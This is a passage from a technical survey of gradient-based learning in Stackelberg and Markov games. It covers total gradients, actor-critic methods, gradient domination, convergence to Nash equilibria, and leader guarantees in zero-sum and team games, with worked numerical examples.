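Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, give separate necessary and sufficient conditions. Both sets require the two gradients to be zero, but the necessary conditions allow flat directions in the two Hessians, while the sufficient conditions require strict downward curvature. A point can therefore meet the necessary conditions without meeting the sufficient ones. If Φ(x) = x³, for example, x = 0 has zero slope and zero curvature, so it meets the necessary condition for the leader,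 but the leader gains by raising x.

The necessary conditions contain the inverse of the follower's Hessian, so they apply only where that inverse exists. Fiez and colleagues give a zero-sum example in which it doesn't. The leader chooses x to maximise xy and the follower chooses y to minimise it, both between −1 and 1, so Φ(x) = −|x|. The leader's best choice is x = 0, where Φ has a kink, and the follower's Hessian is zero everywhere. Fiez and colleagues prove that such exceptions almost never occur in a random smooth zero-sum game. But finite one-shot games, the most familiar kind, are among the exceptions, because their payoffs are linear in each player's action probabilities, which makes the follower's Hessian zero.

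### What the convergence theorems prove

The algorithm of Fiez and colleagues moves the leader along g(x, y) and the follower along its own gradient, with larger steps for the follower. The leader updates before the follower has finished learning, so it evaluates the total-gradient formula at a reply that is still slightly suboptimal.

In a zero-sum game, a small error by the follower has no first-order effect on the leader's step near a stationary point, because the derivative of g with respect to y there is V_xy − V_xy V_yy⁻¹ V_yy = 0. The leader's error shrinks at a rate that depends on the curvature of Φ, and the follower's error shrinks at a rate that depends on the curvature of its own objective. With small enough steps, a point therefore attracts the algorithm exactly when it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. If the algorithm starts close enough to such an equilibrium, its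 distance to the equilibrium falls geometrically. The algorithm also avoids saddles from almost every starting point, so if it converges, it almost surely converges to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

That guarantee is still local. It does not ensure convergence from an arbitrary starting point, and when Φ has several local maxima, it does not make convergence to the highest one more likely.

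In general-sum games, g_y is usually not zero, and each of the two errors adds to the other. Fiez and colleagues prove convergence at a geometric rate near a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, under an extra condition on the Jacobian of the joint update. They also prove convergence with noisy gradients from nearby starts, provided the leader's steps become negligible relative to the follower's. But they cannot rule out that other points also attract the algorithm.

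Learning can stop at a point that is not even a local maximum for either player. Let the leader choose x to maximize 6xy + 7y², and let the follower choose y to maximize 2xy + y². The follower's gradient is 2x + 2y, and the total-gradient formula gives −6x − 8y for the leader. If both players use the same small step size, they converge to (0, 0), where both gradients are zero. When x = 0, the follower's value is y², so y = 0 is its worst possible choice. Along the line y = −x, where the follower's gradient is zero, the leader's value is x², so the leader is also at a minimum. If the follower's step size is more than three times the leader's, (0, 0) no longer attracts them.

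Das and colleagues prove a convergence result for Markov games with one follower, where both players use softmax policies and the follower learns on a faster timescale. Under their assumptions, the follower converges to its best reply and the leader converges to a stationary point of Φ, which they consider the best result a first-order method can achieve without further assumptions. One assumption is that the scores remain bounded. The leader receives no bonus for acting randomly, so if its policy approaches a deterministic one, its scores grow without limit and the theorem does not apply.

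Zenati and colleagues try to build the second-order test into the algorithm. Their method drives the follower's gradient and the leader's total gradient to zero, and uses the joint matrix of their derivatives to cancel the effect of each on the other. The remaining errors shrink only where both curvature conditions hold. In 500 nonconvex trials, the method reached a local Stackelberg equilibrium every time, in a median of 26 iterations. The closest baselines that also always succeeded took a median of 456. Each iteration inverts a matrix that covers both players' variables, so the advantage in computing time may be smaller. The comparison also covers only how quickly the methods reach a local equilibrium, which may not be the best one.

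### Total gradients in actor-critic learning

Much of the experimental work on total gradients concerns a single agent with two learning components. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the values used to compute the actor's gradient. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats the actor as the leader and the critic as the follower, and also tests the reverse.

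Their simplest example has one step. The actor picks a number θ between −1 and 1 and receives −θ²/5. The critic estimates this reward as wθ and adjusts w to reduce its squared error. For any θ other than 0, its best choice is w = −θ/5, which makes the estimate exact, so Φ(θ) is the true reward. The true reward has slope −2θ/5, but the actor's partial gradient, which holds w fixed, is only half that, −θ/5. In simulation, the actor and critic circled the equilibrium at (0, 0) before settling when they used partial gradients, and reached it much more directly with the total gradient. At θ = 0, every w fits perfectly, so the critic's best choice is not unique and the Hessian of its squared error in w is zero, which violates the conditions for the total gradient at the equilibrium itself.

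Zheng and colleagues then modified three actor-critic algorithms and tested each on four simulated control tasks, with the same networks and settings as the originals. With the actor as leader, the modified version matched or beat the original on every task. The gain was clear for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and smaller for soft actor-critic, whose actor already receives a bonus for acting randomly. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the modified version of the basic algorithm did better with one critic step per actor step than the original did with 80 critic steps. Training took about twice as long with the modification.

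It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from anticipating the critic. The critic's Hessian can be nearly singular, so Zheng and colleagues add a constant λ to its diagonal before inverting it. In a direction where the critic's loss has curvature h, this multiplies the response term by h/(h + λ), so the total gradient approaches the partial gradient as λ grows. The continuous control tasks used λ = 500, which leaves about 1% of the response term when h = 5. CartPole used λ = 0, so it is cleaner evidence for the total gradient.

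In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability of earlier versions to the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of applying the inverse Hessian that can fail badly when the matrix is nearly singular. They replace it with the Nyström method, which uses a few randomly sampled columns of the critic's Hessian to build an approximation that takes little computation to invert. This allowed them to reduce λ to 50, which keeps about 9% of the response term when h = 5. Their critic also takes several steps for each actor step.

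They compared the algorithm with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, on eight control tasks with 15 random seeds each. It matched or beat PPO on all of them, and learned significantly better policies on Walker2d and Hopper, where simulated robots learn to walk and hop. A variant with conjugate gradients never did better than the Nyström version. The Nyström version was slower than PPO on simple tasks, but the gap narrowed on complex ones, where the simulator accounts for most of the running time.

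Prakash and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, their general algorithm makes ∇Φ small in polynomial time. The proof requires the follower's loss to be strongly convex, which holds if the critic's estimate is linear in its parameters. The theorem bounds only the size of the gradient, which is also small near a minimum or a saddle, although they describe the resulting point as satisfying the necessary conditions for a local strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

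The theorem also does not closely match the experiments, where the critic was a neural network with two hidden layers. For a critic with p parameters, the proof requires on the order of p·log(1/δ)/ε⁴ sampled columns, where ε is the target size of the gradient and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For small ε, this is more than the p columns in the Hessian, so the theorem does not explain why a few columns are enough.

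A critic is trained to help its actor, so success in actor-critic methods may not carry over to agents with separate interests. *Stackelberg Policy Gradient* (Vu, Alumbaugh and colleagues, 2022) used a tournament to compare leaders, followers and simultaneous learners in zero-sum and other Markov games. Leaders did better during training, but when the trained agents played one another, leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous learners. This may be because a leader's policy is tailored to a follower that adapts to it, and a trained opponent no longer adapts.

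## Why are stationary points globally optimal for one learner but only Nash equilibria for many?

The theorems in the previous section show that a leader reaches a stationary point of Φ, but not how good that point is. For a single agent in a finite Markov decision process, every stationary point is a global maximum if the starting distribution gives every state positive probability and the agent adjusts its action probabilities directly. This holds even though the value is not concave, and the proof shows why the guarantee fails when other agents learn too.

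### The performance difference lemma

The proof rests on an identity that Agarwal and colleagues take from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. Let π be the current policy, with value function V(s) and advantage A(s,a), and let π′ be any other policy. Write d′ for the visitation distribution of π′. Then

V(π′) − V(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s,a).

The advantages belong to the current policy, but the visits belong to the new one.

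To see why this holds, suppose the agent follows π′ and records r + γV(s_next) − V(s) at every step. In the discounted sum of these records, every V(s) except the first cancels against a term from the step before, so the total is the discounted reward of π′ minus V(s₀). The average of this total is the left-hand side. The average record for a given state and action is A(s,a), so the same average is also the expected sum of discounted advantages along the path, which is the right-hand side.

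### Gradient domination

Let π′ be an optimal policy π*, and let d* be its visitation distribution from the starting distribution ρ. The agent may train from a different starting distribution μ, in which case d_μ is the current policy's visitation distribution.

No policy can collect more in a state than the largest advantage available there, so

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d*(s) max_a A(s,a).

The advantages average to zero under π, so the largest advantage is never negative. We can therefore replace d*(s) with d_μ(s) if we multiply the sum by the largest ratio d*(s)/d_μ(s).

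What remains is a property of the gradient. Because the derivative under the direct parameterisation is d_μ(s)Q(s,a)/(1−γ), the first-order gain from moving towards a policy π̄ is

1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d_μ(s) Σ_a π̄(a|s) A(s,a),

which is largest when π̄ picks the best action in every state. Call this largest gain G(π). It is zero exactly when π is a stationary point.

Finally, d_μ(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), because the first step alone contributes that much. Putting the steps together gives the gradient domination inequality,

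V(π*) − V(π) ≤ D/(1−γ) · G(π), where D = max_s d*(s)/μ(s).

D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. If it is finite, a policy with no first-order gain has no gain at all.

### A trap with two states

An agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or move to state 2, with a reward of 0 either way. It can never leave state 2, where one action earns 1 per step and the other −1. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy moves immediately and then earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 9.

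The policy that stays in state 1 and would choose −1 in state 2 has value 0. Moving would be worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the agent has no reason to move. It also has no reason to change its plan for state 2, because it never goes there. The policy is therefore stationary, and it attracts nearby policies, because a learner that moves with a small probability lowers that probability to zero, and then its plan for state 2 stops changing.

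D is infinite here because the optimal policy spends 90% of its discounted time in state 2 and training never starts there. Suppose training starts in each state half the time. In state 2, switching from the action that earns −1 to the one that earns 1 now has a first-order gain of 10, so the policy is no longer stationary. Projected gradient ascent raises the probability of earning 1, and once that probability passes one half, moving to state 2 becomes worthwhile.

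The inequality is also loose in this example. The true gap from state 1 is 9, which the performance difference lemma gives exactly: (0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 2)/0.1 = 9. With D = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, gradient domination guarantees only that the gap is at most 1.8 × 10 × 10 = 180.

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether gradient ascent on softmax scores needs a starting distribution that covers every state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that it does, using an example in which every state leads only to itself. In that example, the agent never learns what to do in a state where training never starts. The resulting policy is still optimal from the states where training does start, so the two-state trap is more damaging.

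Coverage can also fail in practice when every state is reachable. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where the only reward is at the far end. They consider policies that give every action some probability, but give the action that moves toward the reward a probability below 1/4. With H = 600 and a discount factor of 600/601, the gradient at such a policy has norm below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimal value. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop there immediately. Methods that explore deliberately can solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples, so the difficulty is specific to following the gradient.

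### Why the value need not be concave

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, explain the result through a simpler problem: choose a policy for the present step only, and follow the current policy π afterwards. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of this one-step objective at π equals the gradient of the full value. They show that every stationary point is optimal, given coverage and enough smoothness, if

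- for every policy in the class, the class also contains a solution to its one-step problem;
- the one-step objective has no suboptimal stationary points.

A finite Markov decision process with direct parameterisation meets both conditions because the class contains every policy and the one-step objective is linear in the action probabilities. For example, in the two-move corridor, the value 0.9pq is linear in each probability when the other is fixed. A policy at a stationary point therefore solves its one-step problem, and a policy that no one-step change can improve is optimal.

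It isn't enough for the class to contain an optimal policy. In Bhandari and Russo's example, an agent chooses at every step whether to be in the left or the right state next. Staying left costs 1, staying right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. Suppose that the agent must choose right with the same probability θ in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even start, its value is

−10.5 − 17.5θ + 27θ².

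Always going right is optimal and has a value of −1. But the value falls as θ rises from 0 to about 0.32, so gradient ascent from any θ below that point ends at θ = 0, with a value of −10.5. The one-step improvement on always going left is to stay in whichever state the agent is in, and no single θ can express that policy.

Policies that share parameters between states, such as neural networks, can have this problem. Bhandari and Russo also bound the loss when the policy class comes close to containing each one-step solution. Suppose the current policy is a stationary point, and the best one-step policy in the class falls short of the best overall by ε, averaged over the states the current policy visits. Then the current policy's value is at most Dε/(1−γ)² below the optimum. At θ = 0 in their example, ε is only 0.055 and D is 1.9, which gives a bound of 10.45. The actual loss is 9.5, so a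 small shortfall at each step can lead to a loss nearly as large as the bound allows.

### How fast one learner gets there

With exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove that projected gradient ascent finds a policy within ε of the best after at most about

64γ|S||A|D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²)

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is a worst-case figure. For the two-state problem with an even start and an error of 0.1, it comes to about 300 billion steps, once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 as the theorem requires. With the theorem's step size, a learner that starts at the trap actually needs about 10,000.

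The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is a stronger form of gradient domination and gives much faster convergence. For a function f with maximum f* and no constraints, it requires

f* − f(x) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖² / (2m) for some m > 0.

The quadratic inequality squares the gradient, so the gradient must stay fairly large near the maximum. With m = ½, a gap of 0.0001 requires a gradient of at least 0.01. If L bounds how fast the gradient changes, each ascent step of size 1/L multiplies the gap by at most 1 − m/L, so the gap shrinks geometrically. Direct parameterisation alone gives only the linear inequality. Bhandari and Russo show that adding a strongly convex penalty on near-deterministic policies gives a quadratic version.

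### The weaker inequality for softmax policies

The extra factor π(a|s) in the softmax derivative weakens gradient domination. Mei and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions that earn 5, 4 and 4. If the policy picks the best action with probability 0.002 and splits the remaining probability almost evenly between the other two, its value is 0.998 below the optimum, but its gradient has length at most 0.003. Making the best action rarer shrinks the gradient further and hardly changes the gap, so no fixed multiple of the gradient's length bounds the gap for every policy.

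Mei and colleagues prove an inequality whose constant varies with the policy:

‖∇V‖ ≥ min_s π(a*(s)|s) / (√|S| · max_s d*(s)/d_μ(s)) · (V(π*) − V(π)),

where a*(s) is the optimal action in state s. They also show that, with a covering start and exact gradients, the optimal actions' probabilities stay above some positive number c throughout training. It follows that the error falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and they prove that plain softmax gradient ascent cannot do better.

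However, the bound contains 1/c², and c depends on where training starts. In one of the paper's simulations, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 steps. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it moves towards a suboptimal action and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape.

An entropy bonus changes the exponent in the inequality. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) writes the general form as

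‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ C(θ) · (f* − f(θ))^(1−ξ).

Mei and colleagues obtain ξ = 0 for plain softmax and ξ = ½ with an entropy bonus. The second case is a PL condition whose constant depends on the policy. Convergence is then geometric, but to the optimum of the objective that includes the bonus. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) proves a similar non-uniform inequality for a wider family of policies and regularisers.

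### Several agents

The single-agent argument applies to each agent separately, as long as the others' policies stay fixed. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ C · max over π̄ᵢ of (π̄ᵢ − πᵢ) · ∇ᵢVᵢ(π),

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient in agent i's own policy. C is the largest ratio between how often the agents visit a state after agent i's change and how often they visited it before. If every joint policy visits every state, which a starting distribution with weight on all states ensures, C is finite.

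At a stationary joint policy, the right-hand side is zero for every agent, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also stationary, so the two notions coincide. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equivalence in games that stop at random instead of discounting. It adds that if a joint policy is stationary up to an error of ε, it is a Nash equilibrium up to an error proportional to ε.

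*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* extends the equivalence to agents whose objectives are not sums of rewards, such as imitating an expert's pattern of behaviour or spreading a team's visits over an area it patrols. The objective must be differentiable and concave in how often the agents visit each state and take each action there. Arguments based on value functions no longer work, because such an objective doesn't add up step by step, but a gradient domination inequality still holds for each agent. The paper uses this inequality to complete the existence proof described earlier.

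### Why the guarantee stops at Nash

In the inequality for several agents, the other agents' policies are the same in both values on the left. It therefore can't rule out improvements that require several agents to change at once, even when all of them want the same thing. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities x and y, each expects

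2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

The derivative in x is 3y − 1, and the derivative in y is 3x − 1. Both are negative at x = y = 0, so neither agent gains by trying A alone, and both keep earning 1 when they could earn 2. With small steps, gradient ascent ends at this point whenever x + y starts below 2/3, which is the case for two ninths of all starting points.

Independent policies meet one of Bhandari and Russo's conditions but can fail another. They include every deterministic joint policy, so the class still contains a solution to each one-step problem. But the one-step objective now contains products of the agents' probabilities, so it can have suboptimal stationary points. With two agents and two actions each, a central controller that chose the probabilities of all four joint actions would have a linear objective, which has no such points. But with ten agents and five actions each, the controller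 would need nearly ten million probabilities per state, compared with 50 for independent agents.

A leader may be able to do better than even the best Nash equilibrium. In the earlier commitment game, the leader gains by getting the follower to switch from Left to Right. The gradient domination inequality doesn't account for this gain because it holds the follower's policy fixed at Left.

### Stationary points that learning never reaches

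The equivalence does not ensure convergence either. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let u and v be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The first player's value is 4uv, and the second's is −4uv. The only stationary point is u = v = 0. But if both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, u² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² at each step, so their policies spiral away from the equilibrium until they reach the edge of the policy set.

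Daskalakis, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, restore a convergence guarantee in two-player zero-sum Markov games by having one player take much smaller steps than the other. Their proof uses gradient domination for both players. *Gradient play in stochastic games* traces the difficulty in general games to the fact that the agents' gradients need not be the gradient of any single function, so no quantity is guaranteed to increase with every step.

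A Nash equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by changing its policy alone. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that exact gradient play reaches a strict equilibrium in finitely many steps if it starts close enough, but the guaranteed neighbourhood can be tiny. For the equilibrium at B in the coordination game, the theorem covers only starts where each agent chooses A less than 0.4% of the time, although the region that actually leads to B extends to x + y = 2/3.

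Giannou and colleagues show that agents who estimate their gradients from play can converge to equilibria at which the joint gradient satisfies a second-order condition like the one for a strict maximum. If the agents start near such an equilibrium, their squared distance to it falls in proportion to 1/√n after n episodes, with high probability. For deterministic equilibria, a small change to the projection step gives convergence in finitely many episodes. These results help learners that are already near an equilibrium, but a game may have no strict equilibrium; matching pennies, for example, has none.

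### Markov potential games

Convergence from any start is possible when one function captures every agent's incentives. In a Markov potential game, there is a function φ(s,a) of the state and joint action such that, whenever one agent changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as the expected discounted sum of φ, from every starting state. Let Ψ(π) be the average of that sum over the starting distribution. Each agent's gradient is then the gradient of Ψ with respect to its own policy, so when all agents follow their own gradients, they jointly perform gradient ascent on Ψ. The simplest case is a game in which all agents share the same reward.

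*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that exact gradient play in such games converges to Nash equilibria. Define the Nash gap of a joint policy as the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The average squared gap over T steps is at most ε² once T reaches

64M²(Ψ_max − Ψ_min)|S| Σᵢ|Aᵢ| / ((1−γ)³ε²),

where M is the largest ratio between how often any two joint policies visit a state. The bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, while a central controller's grows with their product.

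Agents that have to estimate their gradients learn more slowly. The number of samples that paper's algorithm needs grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error ε takes 64 times as much data. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* reduces this to 1/ε⁵ for a broader class of potential games when agents learn from their own play, and to 1/ε⁴ when they can query a simulator.

The potential condition requires more than a potential game in each state, because actions also affect which states come next, and agents may disagree about where they want to go. Even when it holds, learners may converge to a Nash equilibrium that isn't the best one. At least one global maximum of Ψ is a deterministic Nash equilibrium, but every strict equilibrium is a strict local maximum of Ψ, and learners can get stuck there. An equilibrium in which every agent gives every action positive probability is never a local maximum unless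 Ψ is constant. In the coordination game, for example, x = y = 1/3 is a saddle point between the good equilibrium and the bad one.

The three-firm market from the previous section has a potential too, although its firms choose quantities instead of action probabilities. With outputs x, y₁ and y₂, it is

Ψ = x + y₁ + y₂ − x² − y₁² − y₂² − xy₁ − xy₂ − y₁y₂.

This function is strictly concave, so gradient play with small steps converges to its only maximum from any starting point. That maximum is the equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, so the leading firm does not reach the commitment that would earn it more profit.

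## In which games does the guarantee reach the leader?

The gradient domination inequality holds the other agents' policies fixed, so it doesn't by itself bound the leader's gain in Φ. In a zero-sum game with one follower, however, the follower's response can only reduce that gain, so the single-agent guarantee also applies to the leader.

### The zero-sum proof

Let V(x, y) be the leader's value when it plays x and the follower plays y. The follower minimises V, so Φ(x) is the minimum of V(x, y) over y. Suppose y is a best reply to x, and take any other leader policy x′. The follower could keep playing y against x′, and its best reply to x′ is at least as bad for the leader. So

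Φ(x′) ≤ V(x′, y),

and subtracting Φ(x) = V(x, y) gives

Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ≤ V(x′, y) − V(x, y).

The right-hand side is the leader's gain against a fixed opponent, so gradient domination applies:

Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ≤ D/(1−γ) · max over x̄ of (x̄ − x) · ∇ₓV(x, y).

D is the distribution mismatch coefficient for the leader's best policy against y. It is finite for every y if the starting distribution covers all states.

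If y is the only best reply to x, Danskin's theorem gives ∇Φ(x) = ∇ₓV(x, y), even when y lies at a corner of the policy set. If x is also a stationary point of Φ, then ∇ₓV(x, y) is zero, so no other commitment is better for the leader than x.

The two-state game from the first section shows how loose the argument is. When the row player picks its first action 80% of the time in both states, the column player's best reply holds the row player to −1.26. If that reply stayed fixed, the row player could switch to its second action everywhere and earn 14.74, a gain of 16. But the column player adjusts its reply, so even the row player's best commitment earns only 4.74, a gain of 6.

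In a general-sum game, a new reply from the follower can help the leader, as the switch to Right does in the commitment game, so Φ(x′) can exceed V(x′, y).

### When the follower is indifferent

The proof so far assumes a unique best reply, but a leader's best commitment in a zero-sum game often leaves the follower indifferent. In the two-state game, let q be the probability that the row player picks its first action in state 1. That state contributes

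4.74 · min(2 − 2q, 4q − 1)

to Φ. The slope is about 18.9 below q = ½ and −9.5 above it, so Φ has a kink exactly where it is largest.

At a kink, the slope of Φ in any direction is the lowest slope among the best replies. A policy x is therefore stationary if, for every direction, some best reply leaves the leader with no first-order gain. This reply may differ from one direction to another, but the proof uses a single reply y for all of them.

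The minimax theorem implies that some weighted average of the gradients ∇ₓV(x, y), taken over best replies y, leaves no gain in any direction. It remains to show that this average equals the gradient for a single best reply.

Let λ(s,b) = d(s) · y(b|s) be the discounted share of time that the follower spends in state s playing action b. In this notation, the gradient formula that Daskalakis and colleagues derive becomes

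∂V/∂x(a|s) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_b λ(s,b) Q(s,a,b),

where Q(s,a,b) is the leader's value when the players choose a and b once in state s and then follow their policies. If the starting distribution covers every state, all best replies to x give the leader the same value from every state. They therefore share the same Q, and the gradient is linear in λ.

Averaging the frequencies λ of several best replies gives the frequencies of a policy that plays b in state s with probability λ(s,b) / Σ λ(s,b′). With x fixed, the leader's value is also linear in λ, so this policy gives the leader the same value and is also a best reply. Its gradient is the average we wanted, and the proof works with this reply as y.

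In the two-state game, weights of ⅔ on the slope of −9.5 and ⅓ on the slope of 18.9 average to zero. These weights correspond to the column player picking its first action two thirds of the time in state 1, which is its equilibrium policy. More generally, a stationary x and the reply constructed in the argument form a Nash equilibrium.

### A slow leader and a fast follower

The proof shows that a stationary commitment is optimal, but the leader still has to reach one while the follower is learning. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that this works if one player takes much smaller steps than the other. The slow player acts as the leader, because the fast player has time to approach its best reply between the slow player's moves.

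The games stop with probability at least ζ at every step, which replaces discounting. Each player estimates its gradient from its own actions and rewards in complete episodes, without observing the other player's actions. Both players also choose a random action with a small probability, which bounds the variance of these estimates. They coordinate only once, to decide which of them will learn slowly.

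The analysis rests on two-sided gradient domination. For each player, the shortfall from a best reply to the other's current policy is at most

C · (G/ζ + 2e/ζ³),

where G is the player's largest first-order gain, e is its probability of exploring and C is a mismatch coefficient. The leader's inequality makes nearly stationary commitments nearly optimal, as in the proof above. The follower's inequality ensures that it can get close to a best reply by following its own gradient.

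C depends only on the states that best replies visit. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game that never starts in one of its states, though some pairs of policies reach it. A coefficient defined over all pairs would be infinite, but C is finite because neither player's best replies reach that state.

Kinks create a second difficulty for an algorithm. In matching pennies, let u be the amount by which the leader's probability of heads exceeds one half. Then Φ(u) = −2|u|, whose slope has size 2 arbitrarily close to the maximum. A small gradient is therefore no use as a sign of progress. Daskalakis and colleagues use a smoothed version of Φ called the Moreau envelope. For a maximising leader it is

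Φ̃(x) = max over x′ of Φ(x′) − ℓ‖x′ − x‖²,

where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient of V changes. If x̂ is the maximising x′, the envelope's gradient is 2ℓ(x̂ − x). It is small when x is close to a point where Φ is nearly stationary. In matching pennies ℓ is 4, and near the maximum the envelope is −4u², whose slope shrinks steadily to zero.

They then bound the leader's shortfall by a constant times the length of the envelope's gradient, plus an error from exploration. Their proof has a gap at ties, because it establishes an inequality only where Φ has a gradient and then applies it at x̂, which can be a kink even if x is not. In matching pennies, for instance, x̂ is the kink for every x near the kink. For Markov games, the argument from state–action frequencies covers the case where x̂ is a kink.

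For a target error ε, the theorem sets the leader's step size in proportion to ε^10.5 and the follower's in proportion to ε^6. Leaving constants aside, ε = 0.1 makes the leader's steps about 30,000 times smaller. After N episodes with leader policies x₁, …, x_N, the guarantee is

E[(Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(x_N))/N] ≥ max Φ − ε.

N grows as 1/ε^12.5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by nearly 5,800. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ζ^48.5. It shows that the time needed is polynomial, but it can't be used to estimate how long training takes. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and expect others can improve them.

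The guarantee holds only on average over the run. A leader that draws one of its past policies at random is within ε of the best value in expectation, but its last policy may be worse. Averaging the policies works in one-shot zero-sum games but can fail here because V is not concave in the leader's policy. The theorem covers only the slow player, but one can get a good policy for the other player by running the algorithm again with the roles reversed.

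### Why equal step sizes are harder

With equal step sizes, players would not need to agree on roles. One candidate method is extragradient, in which each player takes a trial step, then updates its original policy using the gradient at the trial point. The standard proof that it converges without convexity assumes the Minty condition, which requires a point z* such that, from every joint policy, the players' combined first-order gain from moving towards z* is nonnegative.

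Daskalakis and colleagues show that the condition fails even in a game with one state and two actions per player. In one version of their example, the game stops with probability ½ when the leader plays its first action and always stops when it plays its second. The leader's reward per round is as follows.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 1 | −0.1 |
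| Leader's second action | 0.1 | 0 |

The follower always prefers its second action, and the leader's best response is also its second action, so the only equilibrium has value 0. Suppose both players start with their first actions. Moving towards the equilibrium gives the follower a first-order gain of 2.2 but the leader a first-order loss of 3.8, because the leader earns 2 when both play their first actions. The combined gain is −1.6. No other choice of z* satisfies the condition either.

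This game would cause no difficulty if the follower replied before each of the leader's steps. Φ falls steadily from 0 to −0.2 as the leader shifts towards its first action, so the leader would go straight to its second. The failure of the Minty condition concerns players that learn at the same speed, and it doesn't prove that even they fail to converge. In simulations, the extragradient method reached the equilibrium from this same starting point. Daskalakis and colleagues left a proof of convergence as an open problem.

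Regularisation can also stabilise learning. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) study players whose objectives are general functions of how often they visit states and take actions, like the imitating and patrolling agents mentioned earlier. They add a regularising term that gives the problem a version of the PL condition suited to constrained policies. This lets them prove the first global convergence guarantees for independent policy gradients in these games. Their methods either nest one player's updates inside the other's or alternate between the two players' updates.

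### Several followers or several leaders

The zero-sum proof extends to several followers if they jointly minimise the leader's value. They then act as a single opponent whose actions are combinations of the followers' actions. For any leader policy, this opponent has a deterministic best reply, which the followers can carry out without communicating. The inequality Φ(x′) ≤ V(x′, y) therefore still holds, even if the reply y that the proof constructs at a tie correlates the followers' actions, so every stationary point remains globally optimal.

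The guarantee may not reach the leader even if every follower wants to minimise the leader's value, because the followers may settle on a Nash equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Suppose a leader plays Up with probability x and two followers each choose A or B. The leader loses 5 − x if both choose A, 2 − x if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. Each follower earns what the leader loses. Both followers always prefer to coordinate on A, but coordinating on B is also an equilibrium.

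Let the followers start out choosing A a quarter of the time and then climb their own gradients in small steps. They end at A if x is above ½ and at B if it is below. So

Φ(x) = x − 2 for x < ½, and Φ(x) = x − 5 for x > ½.

A leader that starts above ½ climbs to x = 1, where it gets −4 and no small change improves its payoff. Just below ½ it would get almost −1.5. If the followers always coordinated on A, Φ(x) would equal x − 5 everywhere and x = 1 would be the best commitment. The inequality fails here because the followers switch to an equilibrium that is better for the leader when x falls below ½.

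Several agents may also commit together against one opponent. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies a team whose members share a reward but choose their actions independently, against an adversary that earns what the team loses. In each round of the algorithm, every team member takes a gradient step on its own policy, and the adversary then plays a best reply. The team reaches a nearly stationary point of Φ, where its policies provably form an approximate Nash equilibrium with some adversary policy. The running time is polynomial and, as in Markov potential games, depends only on the sum of the members' action counts.

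A new reply by the adversary cannot help the team, so Φ(x′) ≤ V(x′, y) still holds. But gradient domination now applies to each member separately, not to the team as a whole. In the earlier coordination game, which is a case where the adversary has only one action, the team can get stuck at B. If the members could choose their joint action as one agent, the zero-sum proof would apply and rule this out.

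A best reply by the adversary does not always complete the equilibrium. In matching pennies, every reply is a best reply when the leader mixes evenly, but the leader can gain by deviating unless the adversary also mixes evenly. The 2022 algorithm finds the right reply with a linear program that requires knowing the rewards and transitions. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes that requirement. It subtracts a small multiple of the squared length of λ, the adversary's state–action frequencies, from the adversary's objective. This makes the adversary's best reply unique and gives Φ a gradient, so the players can learn an approximate equilibrium from experience by taking turns to update.

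### Nature as the follower

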